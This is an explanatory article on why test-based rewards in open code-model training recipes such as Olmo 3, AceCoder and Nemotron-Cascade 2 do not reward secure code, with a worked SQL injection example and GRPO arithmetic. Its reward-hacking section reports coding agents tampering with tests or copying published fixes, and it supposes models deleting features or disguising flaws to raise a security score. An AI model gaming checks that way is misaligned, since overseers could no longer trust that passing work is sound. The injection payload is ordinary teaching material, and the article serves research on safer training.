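# Rewards for working code that ignore security in open model training

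## How code models are rewarded and why tests miss vulnerabilities

A code model is a large language model that writes programs from instructions in ordinary language. It first learns to predict text, much of it published source code. Its developers then train it further to make it useful and well behaved, a stage called post-training. When they publish the data, code or scoring rules for post-training so that others can inspect or repeat it, the result is an open recipe.

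Much of post-training depends on a reward, a number that rates each program the model writes, usually by running it. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, reviewed more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025 and found that rewards based on compiling code and running tests still dominate. They also point out that a program can meet its functional requirements and still have security flaws. A functional reward, a training score based only on whether a program passes tests of the requested behaviour, gives such a program full marks.

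### The steps of post-training

*From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a long survey, describes how code models are trained, first on text prediction, then with supervised fine-tuning, and finally with reinforcement learning. Many recipes add a round of preference training before reinforcement learning. Security flaws can go undetected at each step.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect requests with good answers and train the model to reproduce those answers. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, writes the common training methods as a single formula in which every token (a word or piece of a word) has a weight. That weight is always 1 for supervised fine-tuning. An example of vulnerable code therefore counts as much as a safe one, and the model learns whatever habits the examples contain.

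In preference training, a rater, either a person or another model, compares two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Training then makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, either through a separate scoring model or, in Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), directly from the pairs. What the model learns about security depends on what the raters notice.

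In reinforcement learning, a model makes its own attempts at a task. Each complete attempt, called a rollout, gets a reward, and training makes higher-scoring rollouts more likely. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes how developers train code models against test suites and treat code that passes as correct. The open model Olmo 3 learned to code partly from this kind of reward.

Most of these tests are unit tests, short pieces of code that call part of a program with a chosen input and check the result. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a minimal reward function based on unit tests. The function runs the tests on the model's code and returns 1.0 if they all pass, or 0.0 if any test fails or the run takes longer than three seconds. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives partial credit by defining the functional reward as the fraction of tests passed. With either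 method, how the code handles inputs that aren't in the tests has no effect on the score.

### One lookup, written two ways

Suppose a model has to write a function that finds a user's items by name in a database. Here are two answers in Python. The text in quotation marks is SQL, the standard language for database queries.

```python
# Joined strings
def find_items(cur, owner, name):
    cur.execute("SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = '" + owner
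                + "' AND itemname = '" + name + "'")
    return cur.fetchall()

# Bound parameters
def find_items(cur, owner, name):
    cur.execute("SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = ? AND itemname = ?",
                (owner, name))
    return cur.fetchall()
```

The joined version pastes the user's text into the command. The other version sends the command with question marks in place of the values, which it passes separately, so the database treats them as data whatever characters they contain. A unit test might store a lamp belonging to the user wiley, look up "lamp", and check that the right row comes back. Both versions return that row, and both return an empty list for an item that does not exist.

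Now let wiley type `name' OR 'a'='a` as the item name, an input that MITRE's *CWE-89* works through. In the joined version the quotation mark after "name" closes the string, and the rest of the input becomes part of the command:

```sql
SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = 'wiley' AND itemname = 'name' OR 'a'='a'
```

SQL evaluates AND before OR, and 'a' always equals 'a', so the condition holds for every row in the table and Wiley gets everyone's items. The version with bound parameters searches for an item with that literal name and returns nothing. Python's *Improve sqlite3 injection attack example*, a change to the language's official documentation, uses a similar input, `' OR TRUE; --`, which also selects all rows, to warn against assembling queries from strings.

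The joined version has a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can exploit to make a program do something its owner did not intend. The American non-profit MITRE maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public numbered catalogue of types of software weakness. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* defines a weakness as a condition that could contribute to a vulnerability. The weakness in the joined lookup is CWE-89, SQL injection. This mistake is old and well understood, but still common. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* ranks it second, up from third the year before.

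A harmless input can distinguish the two versions if it contains an apostrophe, as the name O'Reilly does, because the apostrophe breaks the joined query. If the test suite happens to include such a name, the joined version fails, but for mishandling an ordinary name rather than for being insecure.

### Wanted behaviour and extra behaviour

Tests were missing security bugs long before language models wrote code. In *Testing for Software Security*, Thompson and Whittaker (2002) observed that ordinary bugs are usually violations of a specification, in which the software fails to do something it should. Security bugs tend to be additions, in which the software does what it should and also does something else. Their example is a media player that plays every file correctly but writes each one, unencrypted, to temporary storage, where a pirate can copy it. Testers look for missing or incorrect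 output, and this player produces the expected output.

A functional test suite lists what a program should do, but the list of things it should not do is open-ended, and the person requesting the program rarely writes any of them down. For example, someone asking for an item lookup would rarely think to add that it must not return other people's items when the name contains a stray quotation mark.

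*When Talk Isn't Code* (2026) describes three programs that the model Kimi-2.6 wrote to reassemble fragmented network messages. All three passed the full public test suite, but attacks on them succeeded in 8 of 9, 8 of 9 and 6 of 7 conclusive attempts. The programs sorted and joined the fragments without checking for overlaps, although the protocol note already listed the overlap rule. Under another condition of the same experiment, Kimi-2.6 wrote programs that discarded messages with overlapping fragments, and attacks succeeded 0, 2 and 0 times out of 9. The public tests checked whether programs reassembled messages correctly, but not whether they rejected messages with overlapping fragments.

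Feedback from tests may make matters worse. In the same study, attacks succeeded 25% of the time against web-protocol programs that MiniMax-2.5 wrote without tests and 42% of the time against those it wrote with tests, even though the second group passed every functional test. The paper's explanation is that repairs aimed at passing a test can introduce a new weakness in the code they change. This result covers one model and one protocol, and the model was repairing its code during a task, not being trained. Still, the pressure is of the same kind as in training, because the model stops repairing its code once the tests pass.

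Models often attempt a defence. *DualGauge* (2025), a benchmark that tests function and security together, found a guard in nine of ten programs that failed because they controlled input poorly. The guards looked reasonable but did not cover the actual attack. In the item lookup, for example, a filter that rejects the word DELETE would stop one attack but let wiley's through. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports that 29.2% of functionally correct samples from four open-weight models failed the security checks of CWEval, a benchmark that also tests both.

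### How a test result changes the model

So far the two lookups simply earn the same reward. What training does with equal rewards, or with slightly unequal ones, depends on the algorithm. A common choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. For each request the model produces a group of G rollouts, and every rollout gets an advantage, which measures how its reward compares with the rest of the group:

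$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. When the reward is given only at the end of an answer, every token in that answer gets the same advantage.

Suppose a model produces a group of four attempts at the item lookup. Two build the query by joining strings, and one uses bound parameters. The fourth also uses bound parameters but adds an input check that accepts only letters, digits and spaces. It fails a unit test that looks up "T-shirt" because the check rejects the hyphen.

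| Attempt | Secure? | Passes all tests? | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined strings | No | Yes | 1 | +0.58 |
| Joined strings | No | Yes | 1 | +0.58 |
| Bound parameters | Yes | Yes | 1 | +0.58 |
| Bound parameters, strict input check | Yes | No | 0 | −1.73 |

The mean reward is 0.75, and the standard deviation is about 0.433 when dividing by the group size, as *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) does in its description of the method. Each pass then gets an advantage of 0.25 / 0.433, or about +0.58, and the failure gets −0.75 / 0.433, or about −1.73. (Dividing by the group size minus one gives +0.5 and −1.5, which changes nothing important.) The insecure attempts average +0.58 and the secure attempts average −0.58. Because the advantage applies to the whole answer, training also makes the line with the bound parameters in the fourth attempt less likely, though that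 line did not cause the failure.

If the suite had no "T-shirt" test, all four attempts would pass, so every reward would equal the mean and the advantages would be zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) makes the general point that a group with nearly equal rewards contributes almost nothing to the update, however many of its answers were wrong. These tests would therefore leave the model with whatever habit it had from earlier training, rather than train it to join strings.

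A missing signal is thus a different problem from a push toward insecurity, and a little algebra shows what separates them. With rewards of 0 and 1, the average advantage of the insecure attempts minus that of the secure ones is

$$\frac{p_{\text{insecure}} - p_{\text{secure}}}{\mathrm{std}}$$

where each p is the share of those attempts that pass. Equal pass rates give no push in either direction, even in groups where some attempts fail. If protections cost test passes, the push is toward insecurity. It can also go the other way. Replace the "T-shirt" test with one that looks up an item called "O'Reilly mug": both joined versions fail, the strict check refuses the apostrophe, and only the plain bound-parameter version passes. The secure attempts now average +0.58 and the insecure ones −0.58.

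This calculation cannot show how often security protections cause code to fail tests in real training, but there is evidence that it can happen. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), a model received explicit security requirements along with its coding tasks. Six tasks that had passed without the requirements now failed, and in four of them the code was stricter than the task required. One program accepted only passwords of at least eight characters, but the test used "pass1". Another would not start with the 11-character secret that the benchmark supplied. The other two failures were plain coding errors.

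A CWEval task in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* had the same result. Given retrieved security examples, the model wrote an input check that rejected valid lists of languages such as "en-US, en; q=0.9", and four of its five samples passed the security test but failed the functional one for this reason. Both studies instructed models to be careful and did not train them, so they probably show more over-strict code than a model would write unprompted. Neither study measures how often training leads to over-strict code.

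### Checking for security directly

The obvious remedy is to add a security reward, a part of the training score that depends on whether the program appears free of vulnerabilities. This requires an automated check that can run thousands of times.

A static analyzer, such as the widely used CodeQL or Bandit, looks for flaws by reading code without running it. It can flag a query assembled from strings by recognising the pattern, without attempting an attack. It can also flag a secure program by mistake (a false positive) or miss a flaw that matches none of its patterns. A clean result also doesn't show that the program works. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) describes a program that CodeQL and Bandit both classed as secure but that crashed as soon as it ran. An automatic repair method had broken the program by simplifying its code to remove potential vulnerabilities.

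*SecureCodeRL* shows how an analyzer can enter the reward. Its formula is a weighted sum:

$$R = 0.6\,R_{\text{func}} + 0.4\,R_{\text{sec}}$$

R_func is the functional reward, and R_sec is 1 when Bandit finds nothing and lower when it finds problems. Suppose R_sec is 0, the worst score, for the joined lookup, and R_func is either 0 or 1. The four attempts above would earn 0.6, 0.6, 1 and 0.4, so the working, secure version would now earn more than the joined ones. Their GRPO advantages would be about −0.23, −0.23, +1.61 and −1.15.

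R_sec can distinguish between programs only if the analyzer finds something. In the pilot evaluation of *SecureCodeRL*, Bandit passed every program, so R_sec was always 1. Another weakness of the sum is that a program with no security findings still earns 0.4 if it fails every test. Masud and colleagues advise against sums in which a secondary score can make up for failed tests, and prefer to count that score only once the tests pass.

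A security test instead runs the program and attacks it, and the program passes only if the attack has no harmful effect. For the item lookup, the test would send wiley's hostile input and check that no other user's rows come back. Such a test is much closer to what a user cares about, but it covers only the attack its writer thought of. *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a benchmark that runs functional tests and then security tests. It cautions that a program may pass and still be open to attacks the tests did not try. For some vulnerabilities, no clear-cut executable test was found, so the benchmark uses a majority vote among language models.

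Security tests are also not enough on their own. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) counts a program as a success only if it passes all the functional and security tests, because a program that returns a constant may never reach the vulnerable operation. For example, a lookup that always returns an empty list is safe from injection but never returns the requested data.

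### Reward hacking and overoptimization

That empty list is also a small example of reward hacking, earning a high training score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), by the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models, describes coding agents that passed ordinary tests by looking up the published fix for a bug or tampering with the tests, instead of solving the problem. The team filtered out poor tasks and monitored what the agents did, which cut the share of tasks resolved through such shortcuts from 28.57% to 0.56% across three variants of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues. The share solved legitimately rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

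A model that joins strings has done the job the tests check, so it is not hacking the reward in this sense, and a monitor that watches for cheating would find nothing. Hacking becomes a security problem in its own right once there is a security reward, because the model can then raise its security score by deleting a risky feature or by writing the same flaw in a form the analyzer does not recognise.

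Reward overoptimization occurs when the score keeps rising during training while the quality it stands for levels off or falls. The Qwen Team argue that this is to be expected of any imperfect measure, because tests cover only a small part of what people want and training widens the gap between the two. *DeepSeekMath* describes the standard precaution as a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model, usually the model after imitation. GRPO builds such a penalty into its objective. The penalty limits how far training can optimize a flawed score, but it measures distance from the reference model, not security. If the reference model already joined strings, the penalty helps preserve that behavior.

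## Olmo 3 and other open recipes: rewards from passing tests

Olmo 3 is a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit. Many developers call a model open when they publish only its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Ai2 also published the training data, the code and intermediate versions of the model, so anyone can trace a coding problem from its source to the reward it produces. Ai2 announced the models on November 20, 2025, in *Olmo 3*, which links to a technical report of the same name by Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025). The report describes models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think, goes through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and then reinforcement learning.

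### From a coding problem to a test suite

For reinforcement learning, the team gathered 104,869 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat. The 23,110 coding prompts, 22% of the total, come from four public datasets: 9,767 from AceCoder, 8,040 from Klear-Reasoner, 3,000 from SYNTHETIC-2 and 2,303 from NVIDIA's Nemotron data. The AceCoder prompts require a single function, while the others require a complete program that reads text and prints an answer, the usual format of programming contests.

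Each problem also needs tests. Klear-Reasoner and SYNTHETIC-2 come with their own, which the team used directly. For the other datasets, OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 did most of the work:

1. It rewrote the problem so that it specified either the function's name and inputs or the reading and printing of text.
2. It wrote a solution. If the dataset already had a reference solution, the team included that in the prompt.
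3. It wrote test cases in the matching format.

The team then ran the tests against the solution. They kept a problem only if its solution passed more than 80% of the tests, and they deleted the tests it failed.

*Training Olmo 3 to Think and Code*, a blog post by the Ai2 researcher who led this work, explains the 80% threshold. If a solution passed less than 80% of its tests, the researcher assumed that the problem was badly phrased or the solution was wrong, and discarded the problem, solution and tests. If it passed more than 80%, the researcher assumed that the problem and solution were good and the few failing tests were buggy. The procedure produced 187,000 sets of problem, solution and tests.

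This is a sensible way to clean up tests written by a language model, but it can also delete a good security test. Suppose GPT-4.1 writes ten tests for the item lookup discussed earlier, and one of them tries wiley's attack. If GPT-4.1's own solution joins strings, it passes the nine ordinary tests and fails the attack. A pass rate of 90% clears the threshold, so the problem stays in the training set and the pipeline deletes the attack test as buggy. The pipeline keeps the test only if the solution is already safe. Most of the problems in these datasets give a test writer no reason to think of an attack, but in every problem it keeps, the pipeline deletes any test that GPT-4.1's solution fails.

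### The verifier and its score

During training, the code verifier runs the model's program on the test cases. Ettinger and colleagues experimented with two ways of turning the results into a reward. For a program that passes k of n tests, they are

$$R_{\text{share}} = \frac{k}{n} \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{all}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } k = n \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Both are functional rewards, and the team's account of reinforcement learning mentions no reward term for security. In the same training run, a language model scores general chat answers for qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy. In principle it could give an insecure program a low score, but the team removed prompts centered on code from the chat data, so it would rarely be given one to score.

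The choice between the two formulas matters more in Olmo 3 than it would in standard GRPO, because the team dropped the division by the standard deviation. The advantage is simply the reward minus the group's mean:

$$A_i = r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)$$

Of the four attempts at the item lookup in the earlier example, only the secure version with the strict input check fails a test, the one for "T-shirt". We can suppose the suite has 16 tests, including that one.

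| Reward | Three passing attempts | Strict input check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 only if all tests pass | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| Share of tests passed | +0.016 | −0.047 |

Partial credit makes the push away from the over-strict attempt 16 times weaker, so it can soften the accidental penalty on a secure program that is slightly too strict. Standard GRPO would remove this difference, because dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages under either formula. Partial credit still does not distinguish joined strings from bound parameters.

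The team also discards every group in which all the rewards are equal and replaces it with other attempts. For the 7-billion-parameter model, they removed easy problems before training. The model tried each problem eight times, and the team dropped those it solved six or more times (a success rate above 62.5%).

With a functional reward, these filters only save computation, but they would interfere with a security reward. The difficulty filter removes tasks that the model always completes, without checking whether its solutions are secure. A security reward would have the clearest signal on the tasks in that group that the model solves sometimes safely and sometimes not. A team that added a security reward would therefore also have to change how it selects problems.

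Olmo 3 also omits the penalty for drifting away from the reference model. Ettinger and colleagues report that removing it did not lead to overoptimization. That finding is limited to what their benchmarks measure, and those scores could stay the same even if training made the model's code less secure. The coding benchmarks for the finished models (HumanEvalPlus, MBPP+ and LiveCodeBench) score programs by running tests, and the safety benchmarks cover refusals of harmful requests, social bias, toxic text and knowledge useful for weapons.

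### How short tests produced slow programs

The blog post also describes tests that rewarded slow code. Training on GPT-4.1's tests raised scores on HumanEval and MBPP, two benchmarks of short Python functions, but the researcher struggled to make progress on LiveCodeBench, which uses harder contest problems. The model's attempts showed that it was learning to write brute-force solutions, which try every possibility, and generally failed to produce the faster algorithms the problems called for. Slow programs could finish in time on the short inputs in the generated tests, but not on the long inputs in LiveCodeBench.

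The reward has the same gap for speed as for security. The tests could not distinguish fast programs from slow ones, so the reward did not favor fast ones. The post calls this limit a "verification ceiling", a term it takes from another paper.

The researcher's remedy was SYNTHETIC-2, whose tests come from real contests and include very long inputs. Some inputs were hundreds of megabytes and exhausted the training machines' memory, so the team moved the test runs to a cloud service. The model still fell short on LiveCodeBench, even when the researcher trained it directly on the benchmark's problems to check how well it could do at all. According to the post, reinforcement learning cannot strengthen behavior that a model never shows. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions from QwQ, a stronger reasoning model, did help.

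A security reward would have the same limit. It can make bound parameters more common in a model that sometimes uses them. But if none of a model's attempts at a task includes the right defense, they all get the same low security score, so the model first needs examples to imitate.

### AceCoder and Nemotron-Cascade 2

AceCoder, Olmo 3's largest source of coding prompts, is also a training recipe. *ACECODER* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) started from about 124,000 Python problems in public datasets. GPT-4o-mini turned each one into a question in the style of LeetCode, a website of programming puzzles, and wrote around 20 tests for it. Another model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, then wrote a solution. The team deleted every test that this solution failed, and dropped questions with fewer than five remaining tests. The final dataset had 87,149 questions with about 16 tests each.

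The filter works like Olmo 3's, so it also discards a correct attack test if the solution is vulnerable. The rewriting may matter more. One of the source datasets consists of functions from public code, some of which presumably handled files, databases or web requests. A puzzle that a model can test with a few inputs and outputs has little room for these, so the rewriting probably removes much of the context in which vulnerabilities arise.

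For reinforcement learning, AceCoder gives a reward of 1 if a program passes all its tests and 0 otherwise. (The team also tried a separate scoring model trained on pairs of programs with different pass rates.)

*Nemotron-Cascade 2*, a recipe that NVIDIA published in March 2026, uses the same rule on harder problems. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) took problems from contest websites and removed those that the model GPT-OSS-120B solved in all eight of its attempts, which left about 3,500. The model being trained makes 16 attempts at each problem, and an attempt earns a reward only if it passes every test.

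The stated purpose of this strict rule is to avoid reward hacking. With partial credit, a program could earn points by handling only the easy cases or by printing a common answer. All-or-nothing scoring gives no points for either, but it doesn't penalize programs that solve the problem unsafely.

The first version of the recipe also rewarded only programs that passed every test, but it gave even a passing program 0 if the model's reasoning slipped into a language other than the prompt's. The developers disliked this mixing of languages and could detect it easily, so they penalized it in the reward. A code reward therefore doesn't technically have to consist of tests alone.

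### Why contest programs give an attacker little to do

A typical contest program, such as one that finds the shortest route through a graph, reads some numbers, computes an answer and prints it. It has no database, user accounts or network connection, and whoever supplies the input also receives the output. The item lookup was dangerous because wiley could reach other people's rows, but a contest program like this holds no one else's data.

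A static analyzer would therefore often find nothing, as Bandit did in the *SecureCodeRL* pilot. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so a security score that is the same for every attempt cancels out. Adding even a perfect analyzer to a contest recipe could leave training almost unchanged.

There are exceptions. Some contest programmers read a list with Python's `eval`, which treats the text it receives as code and runs it:

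```python
numbers = eval(input())        # runs any Python expression
numbers = json.loads(input())  # accepts only data
```

Given the input `[3, 1, 2]`, both lines produce the same list, and both would pass any test that uses ordinary lists. The first line is harmless in a contest, where the organizers write the input, but in a web service it could let a visitor run commands on the server. Bandit warns about `eval`, so a security reward could use that warning in this case.

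In C++, for example, contest programs often reserve an array just large enough for the largest input the problem statement allows, and never check that the actual input fits. Outside a contest, an attacker could send a longer input and overwrite other parts of memory. Yang and colleagues include a million C++ solutions with reasoning in their supervised fine-tuning data, all for competitive programming, so their model trains on plenty of code written for inputs with guaranteed limits. Contest benchmarks cannot show whether the model also omits these checks in other software.

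Contest tests do overlap with security in one respect. A slow algorithm can be a weakness, because an attacker can tie up a server with a few requests that take a long time to process. The long inputs that the Olmo 3 team took from SYNTHETIC-2 penalize slow programs, although the team wanted them for a different reason.

### Tasks from real software projects

The argument that there is little to attack does not apply to recipes that train on real software. SWE-Gym, SWE-smith, R2E-Gym and SWE-rebench V2 are public collections of tasks set in existing code repositories. A model receives a project's code and a problem description, edits the files, and is rewarded when its changes pass the project's tests. These projects can include web frameworks, file handling and login code, where a careless change can create an exploitable vulnerability.

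Yang and colleagues use two of these collections, SWE-Gym and a subset of R2E-Gym, in the last stage of their recipe. The model works as an agent that can search the repository, edit files and run tests, taking up to 200 steps per attempt. It makes 64 attempts at each task. The reward depends on whether the code compiles and which unit tests pass. Yang and colleagues write that these signals "directly reflect functional correctness".

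Project tests can incidentally give some protection against security flaws. Developers who fix a vulnerability sometimes add a test so that it doesn't return. If the model's change undoes the fix, the test fails and the model loses its reward. New code gets no such protection, because nobody has written tests for the flaws it might introduce. A model that adds a search page to a web application can insert user input directly into the database query, which allows SQL injection, and still pass every existing test.

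In an earlier stage of the recipe, the model repairs code without running it. Most of these tasks lack a working environment to run the project, so GPT-OSS-120B rates the quality of each repair instead. The first version of the recipe scored repairs by their similarity to the human-written fix. Either method could sometimes favor secure code, if GPT-OSS-120B notices a flaw or the human's fix is careful. But neither scores security separately, so a developer couldn't tell how much it counted.

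This stage also raised the model's average success rate as an agent on SWE-bench Verified from 49.8% to 50.8%. The paper reports no measure of whether the repairs were secure.

Xiaomi did train MiMo-V2.6, released in October 2026, on security tasks, but those tasks involve reproducing known bugs, not writing safe code. A model could become very good at triggering flaws in other people's programs and still join strings unsafely in its own. The skill may carry over, since a programmer who knows an attack is better placed to prevent it, but a reward for reproducing bugs doesn't measure whether it does.

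### The rewards side by side

In the table, "none found" refers only to the published accounts of each reward. The developers may have considered security elsewhere, for example when they chose examples for supervised fine-tuning.

| Recipe | Task | Reward | Security term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Python functions and contest programs | Share of tests passed, or 1 only if all pass (the team tried both) | None found |
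| AceCoder | Python functions | 1 if all tests pass, otherwise 0 | None found |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2, contest stage | About 3,500 hard contest problems | 1 if all tests pass, otherwise 0 | None found |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2, repair stage | Code repairs, not executed | Rating by GPT-OSS-120B | None found |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2, agent stage | Issues in real repositories | Compilation and unit tests | None found |

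### The case for leaving security out

The most obvious good reason for developers to rely on tests is that checking a program takes little computing time and no human work. Each step of Nemotron-Cascade 2's contest training checks 2,048 programs in 427.2 seconds on 384 processor cores, or about 80 seconds of one core's time per program. Training can also produce results quickly. Zeng and colleagues improved a 7-billion-parameter model's score on HumanEval-Plus by more than 25% in 80 training steps, using 48 hours of GPU time.

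Apart from the effects of time limits and randomness, a program also gets the same test result each time it runs, whereas a language model judge may give the same program different scores. A failed test is hard to dispute because it comes with a specific input and a wrong output. A static analyzer's warning is easier to dispute, and a false positive would lower the reward of a secure program.

These arguments are strongest for contest problems whose organizers wrote the tests, and weaker for the generated tests that make up much of the Olmo 3 and AceCoder data. Zeng and colleagues write that the tests GPT-4o-mini generated contained "severe hallucinations", and their filter removed about 30% of the questions. Running a generated test gives an exact result, but the test may be wrong, and so may the solution used to decide whether to keep it. Both teams accepted a noisy source of rewards and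 worked to clean it up. Noise alone is therefore not a decisive objection to security checks, though a team would still have to show that it can clean them up equally well.

A team's choice of benchmarks may matter as much as what it can check. The Olmo 3 researcher noticed the slow programs because LiveCodeBench scores were not rising, and then looked for better tests. An insecure program would not have scored worse than a secure one on any of the project's benchmarks.

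## CodePrefBench and preference data: what raters and users reward

Preference training could reward security without any special check if whoever picks the better of two programs prefers the safer one. Many open training recipes use a fixed rule instead of a person to pick the better program.

### How comparisons become a score

The usual way to turn comparisons into a reward is the Bradley-Terry formula. A reward model, usually a language model adapted to output a number, gives each answer a score r. The formula treats the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

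$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible. *CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the loss for each pair as −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where r⁺ is the score of the preferred answer and r⁻ is the score of the other. DPO doesn't use a reward model. It replaces each score with a measure of how much more likely the answer is under the code model than under the reference model.

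Suppose raters compare many pairs like the two item lookups, which differ only in how they build the query, and choose the secure version in a share q of cases. If d is the secure version's lead in score, the average loss is

$$L(d) = -q \log \sigma(d) - (1-q)\log \sigma(-d)$$

The slope of this loss is σ(d) − q, so the loss is lowest when σ(d) = q, or d = ln(q / (1 − q)). If raters choose the secure version 85% of the time, the reward model learns to score it about 1.7 higher than the insecure one. At 60% the lead shrinks to 0.4. At 50% it is zero, so training would erase any lead the reward model already gave the secure version.

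If the rater rates a pair as a tie because they see no difference, and the developer drops that pair, it doesn't change how the reward model scores security.

### What developers noticed

*Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, October 2024) introduced CodePrefBench, a benchmark of 1,364 pairs of programs. In 207 of the pairs, one program is secure and the other vulnerable. The vulnerable programs come from CyberSecEval, an earlier benchmark with 351 Python examples that static analyzers had flagged. GPT-4o fixed the flaws, and the researchers reran the analyzers to confirm each fix. GPT-4o also wrote a request for each pair, worded to favor neither program.

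Eighteen software developers judged the pairs. Three developers judged each pair, and the majority decided. Two-thirds of the developers had computer science degrees, and 95% had more than two years of programming experience. A tie counted as half a correct answer.

| Quality | Developers' accuracy | Developers' ties | Best existing model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 84.9% | 18.8% | 68.9% |
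| Efficiency | 74.9% | 10.6% | 81.2% |
| Security | 59.7% | 73.9% | 99.5% |

The developers' accuracy was only 59.7% because they rated most pairs as ties. The percentages work out to 153 ties, 47 correct choices and 7 wrong ones, so when developers saw a difference, they were right 87% of the time. A reward model trained on those 54 choices would learn to score the secure version about 1.9 higher, but the ties, which make up about three-quarters of the pairs, would contribute nothing to its training.

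The developers' confidence would not have revealed the problem, since 80.8% of their confidence ratings on security were "high" and the other 19.2% were "very high". Each developer took about 9 minutes on a security or efficiency pair, compared with 6.8 minutes on a correctness pair. Liu and colleagues estimated the average cost of a pair at $6.10, assuming California's minimum wage. At that price, each correct security label cost about $27.

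Some of the ties may have been right. The benchmark's answers come from static analyzers, and if an analyzer raised a false alarm, the two programs were equally secure. The models' scores also need some caution, because GPT-4o wrote every fixed version, which may have left clues in the style, and a score of 99.5% suggests that the flaws follow familiar patterns. Gemini 1.5 Pro, however, scored 71.3%.

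These developers were judging security. Ordinary preference data comes from broader questions, such as which program a developer would use, which another part of CodePrefBench asked. In an experiment with two of the team's own preference models, accuracy on security fell from 95.2% to 82.6% and from 91.8% to 73.9% when the prompt named no criterion. It's plausible that people also overlook more when nobody mentions security, but this experiment tested only models.

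### Pairs that a rule decides

Many open recipes avoid the cost of human raters by letting a rule pick the winner. For Olmo 3's preference training, Ettinger and colleagues paired an answer from a stronger model with one from a weaker model and treated the stronger model's answer as the better one. Security can enter this label only if the stronger model also writes safer code. Say it does so on a share s of tasks and the weaker model on a share w. If the two are independent, the secure answer beats an insecure one in s(1 − w) of the pairs and loses to one in w(1 − s). The difference is

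$$s(1-w) - w(1-s) = s - w$$

If the stronger model's answer is always preferred, and it writes secure code 70% of the time while the weaker model does so 50% of the time, then only the preferred answer is secure in 35% of pairs and only the rejected answer is secure in 15%. If both models write insecure code equally often, these two shares are equal and the data doesn't favor secure code, however much better the stronger model is at everything else. The recipe could account for security by scanning both answers and dropping any pair in which only the preferred one has a flaw.

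Zeng and colleagues trained AceCoder's reward model on pairs of programs ranked by test results. The preferred program had to pass more than 80% of its tests and beat the rejected one by a minimum margin. A program that builds a query by joining strings passes the same tests as one that uses bound parameters, so the two would never form a pair. The attempt with the strict input check fails only the "T-shirt" test out of 16, so it would also meet the 80% requirement.

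CodeScaler, another reward model for code, uses a harsher rule. Zhu and colleagues trained a code model with GRPO on contest-style problems, saved its attempts, and paired those that passed every test with those that failed any, which gave 52,574 pairs. Under this rule the strict attempt loses to all three others, including both insecure ones. The rule is well justified on functional grounds. A program that passes most of its tests may still be wrong, and code models trained using a version of CodeScaler with a looser threshold scored slightly lower (37.9 against 38.6, averaged over four coding benchmarks).

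CodeScaler scores a program by reading it. A code model trained on its scores did better than one trained on test results from the same problems, averaging 38.6 against 37.0 with 8 billion parameters and 43.4 against 39.1 with 14 billion. The team also added 20,000 synthetic problems that had no tests. In principle, such a reward model could score code that is hard to run, such as parts of web applications, where security matters more than in contests. But CodeScaler learned what good code is from test results, so there is no particular reason to expect it to score a safe query above an unsafe one. Developers could require the preferred program to pass a security check as well, without changing the Bradley-Terry formula.

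### Themis: scoring security separately

In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) tested how well existing reward models recognize secure code, then trained their own. Their benchmark covers correctness, speed, memory use, readability and security in eight programming languages. It has 991 security pairs, 173 of them from CodePrefBench. Most of the others come from vulnerability fixes on GitHub, with the fixed code labeled as better than the code it replaced.

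| Reward model | Source of preferences | Correctness | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceCodeRM-7B | Test pass rates | 82.5% | 57.6% |
| AceCodeRM-32B | Test pass rates | 73.7% | 49.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | General preferences | 87.3% | 75.0% |
| CodeScaler-8B | Skywork, then test results | 87.4% | 73.3% |
| Themis-RM-8B, correctness pairs only | Correctness | 90.3% | 75.6% |
| Themis-RM-8B | All five qualities | 91.8% | 93.3% |

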